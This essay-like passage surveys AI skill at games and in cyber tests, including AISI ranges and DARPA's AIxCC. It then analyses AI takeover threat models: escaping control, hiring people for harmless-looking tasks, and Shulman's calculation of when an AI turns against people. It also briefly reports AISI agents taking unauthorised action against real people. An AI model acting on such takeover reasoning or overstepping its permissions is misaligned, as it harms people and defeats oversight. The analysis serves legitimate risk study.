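The best language model, Gemini 4, is now about as strong as a good club player. Its estimated FIDE rating, based on only 13 games, is close to the average rating of the players who faced Leela in Jerusalem. Judging by its results there, Leela could probably start without a rook against Gemini 4 and still be the favourite.

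*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 44 models could not reliably beat an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Many lost because they failed to produce a valid move. The strongest model tested against an engine, o3 at low effort, was rated about 758 on the Chess.com scale. Progress has still been fast. On the Lichess scale, Gemini 4 is rated about 900 points above o3, which came out 19 months earlier.

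The leaderboard also shows that chess skill is only loosely related to general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no step-by-step reasoning before it answers, is rated more than 500 points above GPT-5.2, which is far better at almost everything else. The most likely explanation is that the older model's training text included a large number of chess games. Ratings also depend on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,963 at high effort and 623 at medium, so a single rating for a model can be very misleading.

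Weaker models play the opening about as well as strong ones, probably from memory, and fall behind later. In Game Arena, they proposed most of their illegal moves in the second half of the game, and these moves often left their king in check.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models on 119 endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Each model played against a strong engine from positions where the model's side could force checkmate, usually within six of its own moves. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22% of its attempts. It had three attempts at each position and won at least one in 39% of positions, but all three in only 6%.

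The models chose the engine's preferred first move in 26% of attempts, compared with about 3% for random choice, but won only 14% of the games that started this way. Small chances of error add up quickly when every move has to be right. A model with an 80% chance of finding a good move each turn has only a 33% chance of finding five in a row.

Models could also try out a line of moves on a copy of the board, but they had to supply the opponent's replies themselves. About a third of these lines stopped at an illegal move. In about half of the cases that Chai and colleagues could compare, the engine's actual reply differed from the one the model had assumed. An ordinary engine doesn't have these problems, because its code generates only legal moves and checks many replies to each.

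### Fifty games nobody had played

Chess and poker are poor tests of whether a model can handle a new contest, because the internet is full of advice about both. Shadarevian and colleagues wrote a program that creates two-player card games by combining parts such as betting rounds, auctions, secret roles and peeking at cards. It discards games that are too long or too unbalanced. The team picked 50 games from 2,000 acceptable ones, making the selection as varied as possible.

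One of the games uses eight cards, from 10 to king in two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips in the pot. Certain hands give their holder a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. After a round of betting, each player can pay for another look, with a 50% chance that it is free, and then both draw a card. More betting follows, and sometimes a round in which both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3. A king is therefore worth no more than a ten, so a model that relied on habits from ordinary poker would misjudge its hand.

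Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. Each pair of models played each of its deals twice, swapping seats the second time, and the models had no memory of earlier deals. A model's strength is its average lead in chips over its opponents, adjusted for how strong they were. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with +0.63 or +0.64, but the top four are too close to rank with confidence. The oldest model, Llama 3.3 70B, came last with −2.56.

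### One factor

Every model does better in some games than in others. Shadarevian and colleagues took each model's strength in each game, subtracted the model's own average, put the models on a common scale and looked for a pattern in the remaining variation. A single factor explained 38% of it. The gap between strong and weak models is wider in games that score high on this factor. Estimation noise alone would produce a factor that explained more than 33% only about one time in 20, and the team found no clear evidence of a second factor.

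The games that score high tend to be ones where the best action depends on what happens later in the deal. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games where this dependence is weakest and 5.0 chips in the third where it is strongest. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes.

Because the calculation removes each model's average, the 38% describes how sharply different games separate strong models from weak ones. This factor is therefore not comparable to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. The averages themselves are better evidence for a shared ability. Differences between them account for about three times as much variation as the models' particular strengths and weaknesses in individual games. Without Llama, which was far behind the rest, the ratio falls to about one and a half and becomes very uncertain.

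### Decisions with zero regret

The researchers calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and used 24 of these to score individual decisions. An action's regret is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available action, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal.

For example, suppose Ann has the king in the three-card poker game from earlier, and Ben bets. Folding loses 1 chip and calling wins 2, so folding has a regret of 3. If she has the queen instead, calling and folding both lose 1 chip on average, so both have zero regret.

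GPT-6 Astra made a zero-regret choice in 99.1% of its scored decisions. Most other leading models did nearly as well in easy games but fell to between 87% and 95% in the hardest games that could be scored. In a separate test against the equilibrium strategy, the five leading models broke even, which is the best possible average result, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

A player can have zero regret everywhere and still be easy to exploit, as Ann is if she always calls with the queen. The models have this flaw. For each situation where equilibrium play is random, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9% of these situations. The flaw matters little in these games, since an opponent who knew about it could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. In a contest where unpredictability matters more, such as hiding missiles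 among shelters, it could be a serious disadvantage.

The 99.1% also comes mostly from the easier games. The games that best separate the models are too large to solve, and the team could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third.

Playing close to the equilibrium can also lose to a weak opponent over a short series. In one small game, the equilibrium strategy bluffs with a jack nine times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff against Llama, which called with a queen every time. Astra couldn't learn from these losses because each match was a single deal.

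When models knew the opponent's strategy, they used it well. The researchers had language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games, then gave other models each program with a plain description of how it would play. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without this information and about 1 with it. An equilibrium program like Libratus cannot use such a description, so this is one way breadth directly helps a player.

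### New kinds of game

To test whether the ranking reflected only skill at betting games, Shadarevian and colleagues built six new games: three card games, a board game with hidden territory, a market in which two companies compete, and a contract negotiation. Ten models played them. The rank correlation between their results and the original leaderboard was between 0.66 and 0.88 for each game and 0.95 for the six combined. In the negotiation, the models that ranked higher on the leaderboard claimed more of each deal for themselves. The five weaker models accounted for nearly all the cases in which a model accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal.

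This could simply mean that better models are better at everything. To test that, the researchers used the text leaderboard of LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A partial correlation measures how well two things agree after removing whatever both share with a third. Call the original games G, the new games N and LMArena L. The formula is

(r(GN) − r(GL) × r(NL)) / √((1 − r(GL)²) × (1 − r(NL)²))

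where r(GN) is the correlation between G and N, and so on. For these ten models, r(GN) is 0.95 and the other two are both 0.72. The result is (0.95 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.90. So a model that plays better than its LMArena rank suggests in the original games usually does so in the new ones too. GPT-6 Astra is an example.

The test doesn't rule out general ability as the cause. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, and a ranking based on mathematics or coding might explain more of the agreement. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the partial correlation is also wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

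The 0.95 correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from the gap between five leading models and five that are smaller or older. A ranking that separated these groups correctly but ordered the models within each at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.76 on average. Skill was still uneven among the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

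### Why the two studies differ

This difference in the range of models explains part of the conflict with Game Arena, where most of the models were leading ones released at about the same time. When players are close in general ability, their particular strengths decide the order. Runners in an Olympic final might finish in a different order at 100 and 400 metres, but all of them would beat a group of office workers at both distances.

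Training on famous games probably explains much of the rest. Developers differ in how many chess games their training data contains and in whether they deliberately train on them. They could not have trained models on games that did not yet exist. Shadarevian and colleagues also found that a game's similarity to known forms of poker made no difference to how well it reproduced the ranking, once they accounted for its complexity.

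The poker tests also measured different skills. Game Arena's models could study an opponent for up to 100 hands, and a model with a consistent bad habit, such as folding too often, kept losing chips because of it. GENSTRAT used single deals, so opponents had no time to discover such a habit.

On this evidence, a more capable model will usually be better at an unfamiliar game than a much less capable one. But general ability is a poor predictor of which of two leading models will win a particular game, and an even worse predictor of how strong either is in absolute terms. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was the best chess player in Game Arena but would still lose to a decent amateur who had studied the game seriously.

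Neither GENSTRAT nor Game Arena included human players, so their results can't show that a general-purpose model beats capable humans at anything. The experiment with the Risk-like negotiation game included people, but not experts. GENSTRAT has no games with more than two players, and Werewolf is the only such game in Game Arena, so they provide little evidence about alliances. Game Arena also leaves out the newest models, and its three games are too few to estimate a general ability.

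### Models that build or call specialists

So far the language models have had to choose every move themselves. But a general-purpose model that can run software can win at chess without being good at it. It can download Stockfish, enter the position and play the engine's move. Game Arena's ban on tools makes sense for measuring the model's own skill, but an opponent outside a tournament can't enforce one.

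When no suitable specialist program exists, a language model can try to write one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash writes programs that play games. The model proposes a change to an existing program, and the system compiles the new version, has it play and records its score. Good versions become the starting point for further changes. As the programs improve, the system gives them stronger opponents.

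Each program combines a search procedure that works the same way in every game with knowledge of a particular game, such as a rough method for judging who is ahead. The model works out this knowledge from the rules. The system tests the two parts separately so that good game knowledge doesn't make a poor search look good. It also checks that programs for games with hidden information don't read the opponent's cards.

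The baseline was the formula that AlphaZero-style programs use to pick which move to examine next. One of the new search procedures multiplies the weight of that formula's exploration bonus by 1 + 0.05 × ln(m), where m is the number of legal moves, so with 35 legal moves the bonus grows by about 18%. In games with hidden information, it adds another 25%. These adjustments are small, but people usually tune such settings by hand for each game.

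Li and colleagues then compared the new procedures with AlphaZero's formula and 14 other standard methods, with a twentieth of a second per move.

| Test games | Share in which the new search ranked above AlphaZero's formula |
|---|---|
| 50 games used in development | 65% |
| 19 established games not used in development | 62% |
| 360 computer-generated games | 70% |
| 17 games with neural networks supplying the game knowledge | 53% |

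The last result is too close to 50% to count as an improvement. Software had turned the written rules of the 360 generated games into working simulators, so automation can evidently supply the simulators that specialists need, at least when the rules are clear.

The programs were still far weaker than dedicated engines, which won nearly every game at medium and full strength. Even against engines on their easiest settings, the programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in small-board Go, but they scored 32–41% in Othello. Li and colleagues conclude that search can help a program make better use of its knowledge of a game but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

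Hidden information caused a different problem. The language model wrote code that guessed an opponent's cards from the opponent's actions, but a clever opponent can act in ways that make the guess wrong. In a small version of poker, adding this code raised the average amount a perfect opponent could win from 0.91 to 1.21 chips. KataGo's attackers had benefited from a similar reliance on opponents playing normally.

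Even so, this approach weakens the contrast between narrow and general systems. A general-purpose model could do some of the work that Leela's developers did to adapt the engine to handicap chess. Chollet's measure excludes specialist programs a system already has, but it would count the ability to produce a new one efficiently.

People still do much of the work. Li and colleagues chose the games, designed the scoring and supplied the template that every program had to follow. The search for better programs also took a lot of computation. An opponent who changes the contest halfway through could leave the model with a specialist for the wrong game and no time to build another. But Ataraxos cost little, which suggests that expense is no longer much of a barrier to building a specialist. A test of how well a model plays unaided therefore gives only a lower limit on how well it could do with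 a computer and a week to prepare.

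## Hacking competitions and simulated networks

AI models that attack or defend computer systems nearly always have their own computer to use, so security tests show what general-purpose models can do with tools. The tests vary in how bounded they are, from puzzles with a fixed answer to copies of company networks in which nobody has listed the possible moves. Real networks also have defenders, who may notice an attack and respond.

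### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, teams race to solve security puzzles, such as breaking into a deliberately flawed program or deciphering a coded message. Each puzzle hides a short piece of text, called a flag, and teams score points by finding it.

In 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest for both human and AI teams. The company's *AI vs Human* reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, at about the same speed as the top human teams. The best AI entrant was CAI, a system built for security work by the company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by CAI's makers, reports the system's results in this contest and two others that year.

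| Contest | Teams | Time CAI was active | Best rank | Final rank | Flags found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 3 hours | 6th | 21st | 19 of 20 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th | 30 of 77 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 24 hours | 14th | 21st | 58 |

The field in the first contest may have been larger, since Hack The Box counts 403 human teams. After CAI stopped, its rank fell because other teams kept scoring. Teams that solve the easier puzzles fastest tend to rank higher early on. CAI still had 47 flags to find in Cyber Apocalypse, so we can't tell whether it would have stayed near the top.

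CAI's makers conclude that puzzle contests of this kind are now a "solved game" for well-engineered AI, but that was not true of the hardest ones. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several contests in 2025. Claude came 30th of 161 teams in one but solved nothing at PlaidCTF, which is much harder. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported in April that AI still couldn't solve most puzzles by itself at the toughest events, such as the contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. These events often make a puzzle worth less when more teams solve it, so the puzzles that AI can't solve decide who wins. 유's *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (2026) reported that an AI system came 18th in the general division of the July final of Codegate, a major Korean contest. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so they are a poor guide to what the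 newest models would do.

Many teams now combine people and AI, which makes it harder to say whether people or AI won. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. CAI won $50,000 at another contest, NeuroGrid, by finding 41 of 45 flags, but people supervised the AI teams there, according to OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

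Human help doesn't always improve an AI's performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people at one live contest often limited their AI assistants by giving poor instructions and leaving out context. An agent that worked alone did well enough to come second overall and cost about $96.

Some organisers have responded by banning AI. The 2026 final of LakeCTF, hosted by EPFL, allowed no language models (EPFL, 2026), but a company cannot impose such a rule on its attackers.

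### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems on software that people depend on, not on puzzles. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it the largest so far for autonomous systems that find and repair security flaws. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs, and the systems earned points for finding flaws, proving they were real and repairing them. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. Seven of the 90 teams reached the final in August 2025, according to CyberScoop.

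DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, of which the finalists found 54 and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and the average cost per completed task was about $152. DARPA also gives success rates of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for repairing them, which would match these counts if the total were 63 instead of 70. At the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

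The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems produced repairs for 11 of them, and that the software's maintainers had independently found one of the 18. This is good evidence that the systems' skill was not limited to planted flaws. But nobody knows how many other real flaws the programs contained, so the share the systems found is unknown. The software also couldn't respond to what the systems did, as a human opponent could.

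### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that people or models can attack without harming a real organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges alongside shorter tasks similar to CTF puzzles. Unlike the shorter tasks, which test one skill at a time, a range requires the attacker to combine many steps, remember what it has learned and recover from mistakes.

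AISI measures the length of the short tasks by how long a human expert would take to complete them. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

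Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did too well for the tasks to measure its ability properly. It succeeded every time at all six tasks that AISI thought would take an expert more than eight hours. The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

AISI's range called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it, up from an earlier estimate of 14. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete all 32. The table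 adds later results, including those for Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
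| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from a security firm, and gave it much stronger protection than the earlier ranges had. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and received no advice on how to do it.

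*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

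AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work. Zero Energy was also smaller and tidier than most real networks, with no real users or cloud services. AISI had to turn off one of the network's security features for technical reasons.

### Defenders who respond

In CTF puzzles and most ranges, the attacker knows that a weakness exists. This makes the task easier, just as a chess puzzle is easier than the same position in a game because the solver knows there is a winning move. On a real network, an attacker can spend days looking for a weakness that isn't there, and has to decide when to give up. Zero Energy removed this assurance, but an error in its setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones, so the test didn't show whether they could have broken through. But experts trying to build a secure network had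 missed the error, and ordinary companies presumably make more mistakes of this kind.

In a test, an AI can also try again after failing. Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of its first ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker with that success rate has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 30% chance if the defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. Being shut out matters less to a criminal who doesn't need a particular target, because trying ten similar companies would give a 97% chance of getting into at least one.

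Defenders of a real network can disconnect part of it during an attack, an option with no equivalent in Go. An exercise by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, shows how much defenders' responses vary in practice. Its red team attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time, with permission, to test their security. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one of them took affected machines off the network within two to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded.

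The red team still gained control of both networks in the end. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the more alert organisation contained the initial intrusion, so a quick response can stop one attempt without stopping a persistent attacker. Unlike a criminal, however, the red team had permission and did not have to worry about arrest.

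These attackers were human, but the response times are still useful for judging Zero Energy, which had automatic protection on its computers but no person or AI to investigate alerts and respond. Even the fastest run took over five hours. That would have given an attentive security team plenty of time to intervene, though a team that ignored its alerts would have made no difference. Without a test against real defenders, we can't tell how often GPT-6.2 Astra would attract attention or how well it would recover after losing access.

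In a two-week project on a real system, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, but AISI's monitoring flagged the models' activity. A model that can find a weakness may therefore still be easy to detect, at least when nobody has told it to hide.

Researchers have tested AI more directly against active human opponents by having it defend networks. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect networks while experienced people attack them. Anthropic reports that Claude came sixth of nine teams in one 2025 event. In March 2026, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in a regional final. In *When the Swarm Met the Swarm*, qweary (2026) describes attacking these agents with another AI system.

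Agents can also act outside the boundary of a test. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It disclosed this in its *Incident Report*.

### Specialised tools and general models

In 2016, the best hacking machines were specialized systems. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge that year was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. DARPA (2016) reports that the winner, Mayhem, became the first machine invited to play in DEF CON's contest. It finished last against the human teams.

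By the time of the AI Cyber Challenge, the leading systems were hybrids. The finalists used general-purpose language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI inside software designed to find and repair flaws. They spent $359,000 on computing in the final, only $82,000 of it on language models. CAI also puts security software around a general model.

General models with fairly simple tools now lead on the hardest ranges. AISI deliberately used a simple setup for its time measurements, and Mythos still reached the limit of what AISI could measure. The two models that solved Zero Energy are also general-purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on that range, while GPT-6 Astra, from a newer generation, succeeded in every completed run.

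Specialised software can still make a large difference when a weaker model is close to succeeding. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, then closed the gap with Mythos. The study of human–AI collaboration found that the underlying model limits performance. Both findings can hold if a harness helps a model use its existing abilities but can't add ones it lacks. Li and colleagues found much the same about search and knowledge in their game-playing programs.

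*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that criminals are already combining ready-made attack software with cheap, capable open models. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A weaker model with good tools is enough to break into a network whose owners have neglected basic security, whereas Zero Energy required a leading model.

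General models probably lead on the hard ranges because breaking into a well-protected network takes many skills. On Zero Energy, the models used knowledge of cryptography, operating system internals and how computers communicate, and they had to write and repair software as they went. A designer can't easily build a specialist for this without knowing which problems will come up. The specialist also couldn't learn everything in a simulator, as Ataraxos did, because no simulator contains every program a company might run. Training on huge amounts of text and code gives a general model some information about most of those programs.

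All this knowledge is still specialised compared with what people can do. Both human experts and models can break into networks without being good at negotiation, biology or poker. GPT-6 Astra, for example, plays chess only about as well as an ordinary club player. It is unclear whether developers could remove most of such a model's other knowledge without losing its hacking skill, or whether the ability to handle unfamiliar problems depends on broad training.

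## The argument that dangerous AI need not be general

Several writers have tried to work out which abilities would make an AI dangerous, and their answers support the argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being good at everything. If skill at hacking is enough, for example, it doesn't matter that GPT-6 Astra plays chess only at club level.

### Dangerous abilities

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises how an AI could use each one.

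| Ability | Use |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

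Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. For its hacking to qualify, an AI would have to outdo all the world's security experts and their software together. But one such ability could lead to others. An AI that excelled at AI research, for example, could improve its own social skills.

Sotala's crucial capabilities only have to be enough to cause a catastrophe. The main examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The better the world's defences, the more skilled an AI would have to be to pose a major risk, for example through a biological attack.

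Sotala also distinguishes two degrees of power. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is enough to dominate the world completely. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least ten million people. An AI that destroyed both humanity and itself would cause a catastrophe without having had a decisive advantage. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that crucial capabilities could appear at any stage between narrow AI and superintelligence.

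*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman agents", meaning AI systems whose strategy in the real world surpasses that of even the most capable human organisations. Such an agent would have to predict how people and groups will behave, persuade them and build coalitions. It would also need to plan and gather resources over years, adjusting its plans as events unfold. World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen tend to have these skills. The definition takes the agent's circumstances into account, so a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop with no money would not qualify.

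### The argument

Together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

1. A few abilities, such as skill at cyberwarfare or biological warfare, are enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. An AI can become good enough at one of them while remaining poor at many other things.
3. It can get any other skills it needs by paying people, persuading them or using software.
4. People would not stop it in time.
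5. The AI, or someone directing it, would use its abilities to do serious harm.

Therefore, an AI could cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent.

All five premises have to be true for any particular disaster to happen. Sotala still worries because there are many possible routes to disaster, and people have to block all of them. If ten independent routes each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40%. That chance would be lower if the same defence blocked several routes.

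### Harm without superhuman skill

The best evidence for the first premise is that people with ordinary intelligence could already cause a catastrophe. Whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Sotala's *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), a Polish translation of the same chapter, also cites the Soviet Union's capacity to produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala attributes the absence of such disasters so far to the values of the people in charge.

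However, a government had built the weapons and given those people control of them. The examples show that a catastrophe doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but they suggest that access is the hard part. An AI without access would have to obtain it by hacking or persuasion, or find a way to do harm that requires very little access. Bostrom has described such a scenario, in which a discovery in synthetic biology lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials.

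The evidence is weaker for hacking. Sotala cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 230,000 computers and disrupted health care, and an attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015. Neither came close to killing ten million people. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the Ukraine war, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. Operators can also keep critical computers physically separate from outside networks.

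Past attacks show only what human hackers have managed, and an AI could be far better. But it would still have to turn control of computers into deaths on an enormous scale. The premise is more plausible for biology, where a single pathogen, once released, could spread by itself, although an AI would need people or laboratory equipment to do the physical work.

### Skill without breadth

KataGo and Ataraxos became superhuman by practising in simulators, but nobody has a simulator for taking over a country. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, add that a program learning a game can return to an earlier position and try another move, which it can't do in the real world.

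They also argue that trial and error works much less well for long plans. Suppose a program receives a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. Its chance of ever reaching the reward is

0.95^H

where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps the chance is 36%, but for 100 steps it is 0.6%, so the program would need about 170 attempts on average to succeed once. That is trivial in a game. An AI trying to take over a government might get one attempt.

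An AI doesn't have to learn strategy by trial and error, because it can learn from written accounts of people's attempts. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay observes that language models train only to predict the next word but still gain a reasonable understanding of how events develop over long periods.

This reply answers the objection, but making it means conceding part of the premise, because a model that learned strategy from a huge range of human writing is not narrow. Strategic skill may require broad knowledge. Cicero needed data on how people talk and act just to play one board game, and a strategically superhuman agent would have to predict people in far more varied situations. Such an agent would be general by most ordinary standards, but it could still be bad at many things, such as handling physical objects, so developers might build it before anything they would call artificial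 general intelligence.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), reports that leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If this continues, the first group to reach one important level of ability will probably be the first to reach many. In the tests on newly invented card games, much the same models also did well throughout. But Pruet and colleagues also discuss "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as cybersecurity.

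These observations are compatible if all of a model's abilities improve together but some are much further ahead. In that case, the first AI with a crucial capability will probably be a general-purpose model with uneven skills, not a specialist like KataGo. Such an AI could be dangerous while still failing at ordinary tasks, so the second premise is true in the sense that matters for safety. But the premise gives little support to fears about truly narrow systems acting alone.

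### Buying what is missing

An AI with one crucial capability might use it to obtain others. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with extreme powers of persuasion could get human researchers to improve it, and that plenty of money and ordinary social skills would probably be enough. Hacking could provide the money and, Sotala adds, compromising information for blackmail.

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out that it is of little use to an adult trying to get a toy from a child or a bone from a dog. Weisiger similarly doubts that any message, however well written, could make soldiers or officials act against their core interests. The experiments in which language models out-argued people don't refute this, because listeners had almost nothing at stake when they changed an answer in a quiz.

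But an AI doesn't need to persuade any particular person if it can approach thousands. Some of them may report it, though. Suppose that one person in 1,000 agrees to help with an attack, one in 100 reports the request and the rest ignore it. The AI has only a 9% chance of finding a helper before somebody reports it. Its chances would be much better if it could divide the work into harmless-looking jobs, since hardly anyone would report those. An AI can therefore hire people for the skills it lacks much more easily when the work looks innocent than when they have to know what it is for.

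### Changing the game

A serious difficulty for the fourth premise is that people who start to lose in the real world can change the rules, unlike in Go. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about an AI that only trades shares but does it well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that the world would shut down the stock markets first, or make buyers come to the trading floor and sign on paper.

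The reply is convincing if people notice early enough and agree on what to do. The person who raised the worry expected the AI to work within an accepted institution, such as a hedge fund or a national military, where its success would look legitimate until it was too late. Closing the world's markets would be extremely expensive, so governments might delay. A trading AI could use its wealth to gain other kinds of power, but it would need more than trading skill to decide how.

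People can also use AI themselves, which raises the level that a hostile AI has to beat. In a comment on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, one reader notes that the bar for "strategically superhuman" would therefore keep moving, and AI might never reach it, however powerful it became. The post's author accepted that this was possible in principle but did not rely on it, because most tools that help people plan, other than brain-computer interfaces, would also help an AI.

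Better tools favour the defenders only if the defenders use them, and one of the two organisations that CISA's red team attacked never responded. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the target, how quickly the attack becomes visible, and whether anyone has the authority to respond.

### A reason to attack

An AI that could do great harm might have no reason to. Sotala uses a simple model, from work by Shulman, of when a rational AI would turn against people:

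P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and each U is the value it places on an outcome. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40, the AI attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If it expects a rival AI to take over soon, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it would attack with any chance above 5%. If people could also punish a failed attack, making failure worth −20, the required chance would rise from 5% to about 21%.

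A weak AI might therefore attack before it had anything close to a decisive advantage. Sotala describes a scenario in which many such AIs try to break free, each expecting to fail but believing that its chances will only get worse. They cause catastrophic damage before people contain them.

In the model, the AI has goals, understands its situation and compares possible futures. KataGo does none of this, and nothing in its training would lead it to pursue anything outside the board. A narrow system is therefore much less likely than a general-purpose agent to start an attack by itself, though someone else could still use it to carry one out.

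### Three-dimensional chess

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many technical tasks, including hacking. But they doubt it will take over through "three-dimensional chess", meaning long-term plans too complicated for any human to follow.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals. An engineer designing a bridge has a short-term goal, and others can judge the design before anyone builds it. A chief executive's ten-year strategy is hard to judge until the decade is over. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that AI could take control of the world only if AIs with long-term goals were far more powerful than people assisted by short-term AI.

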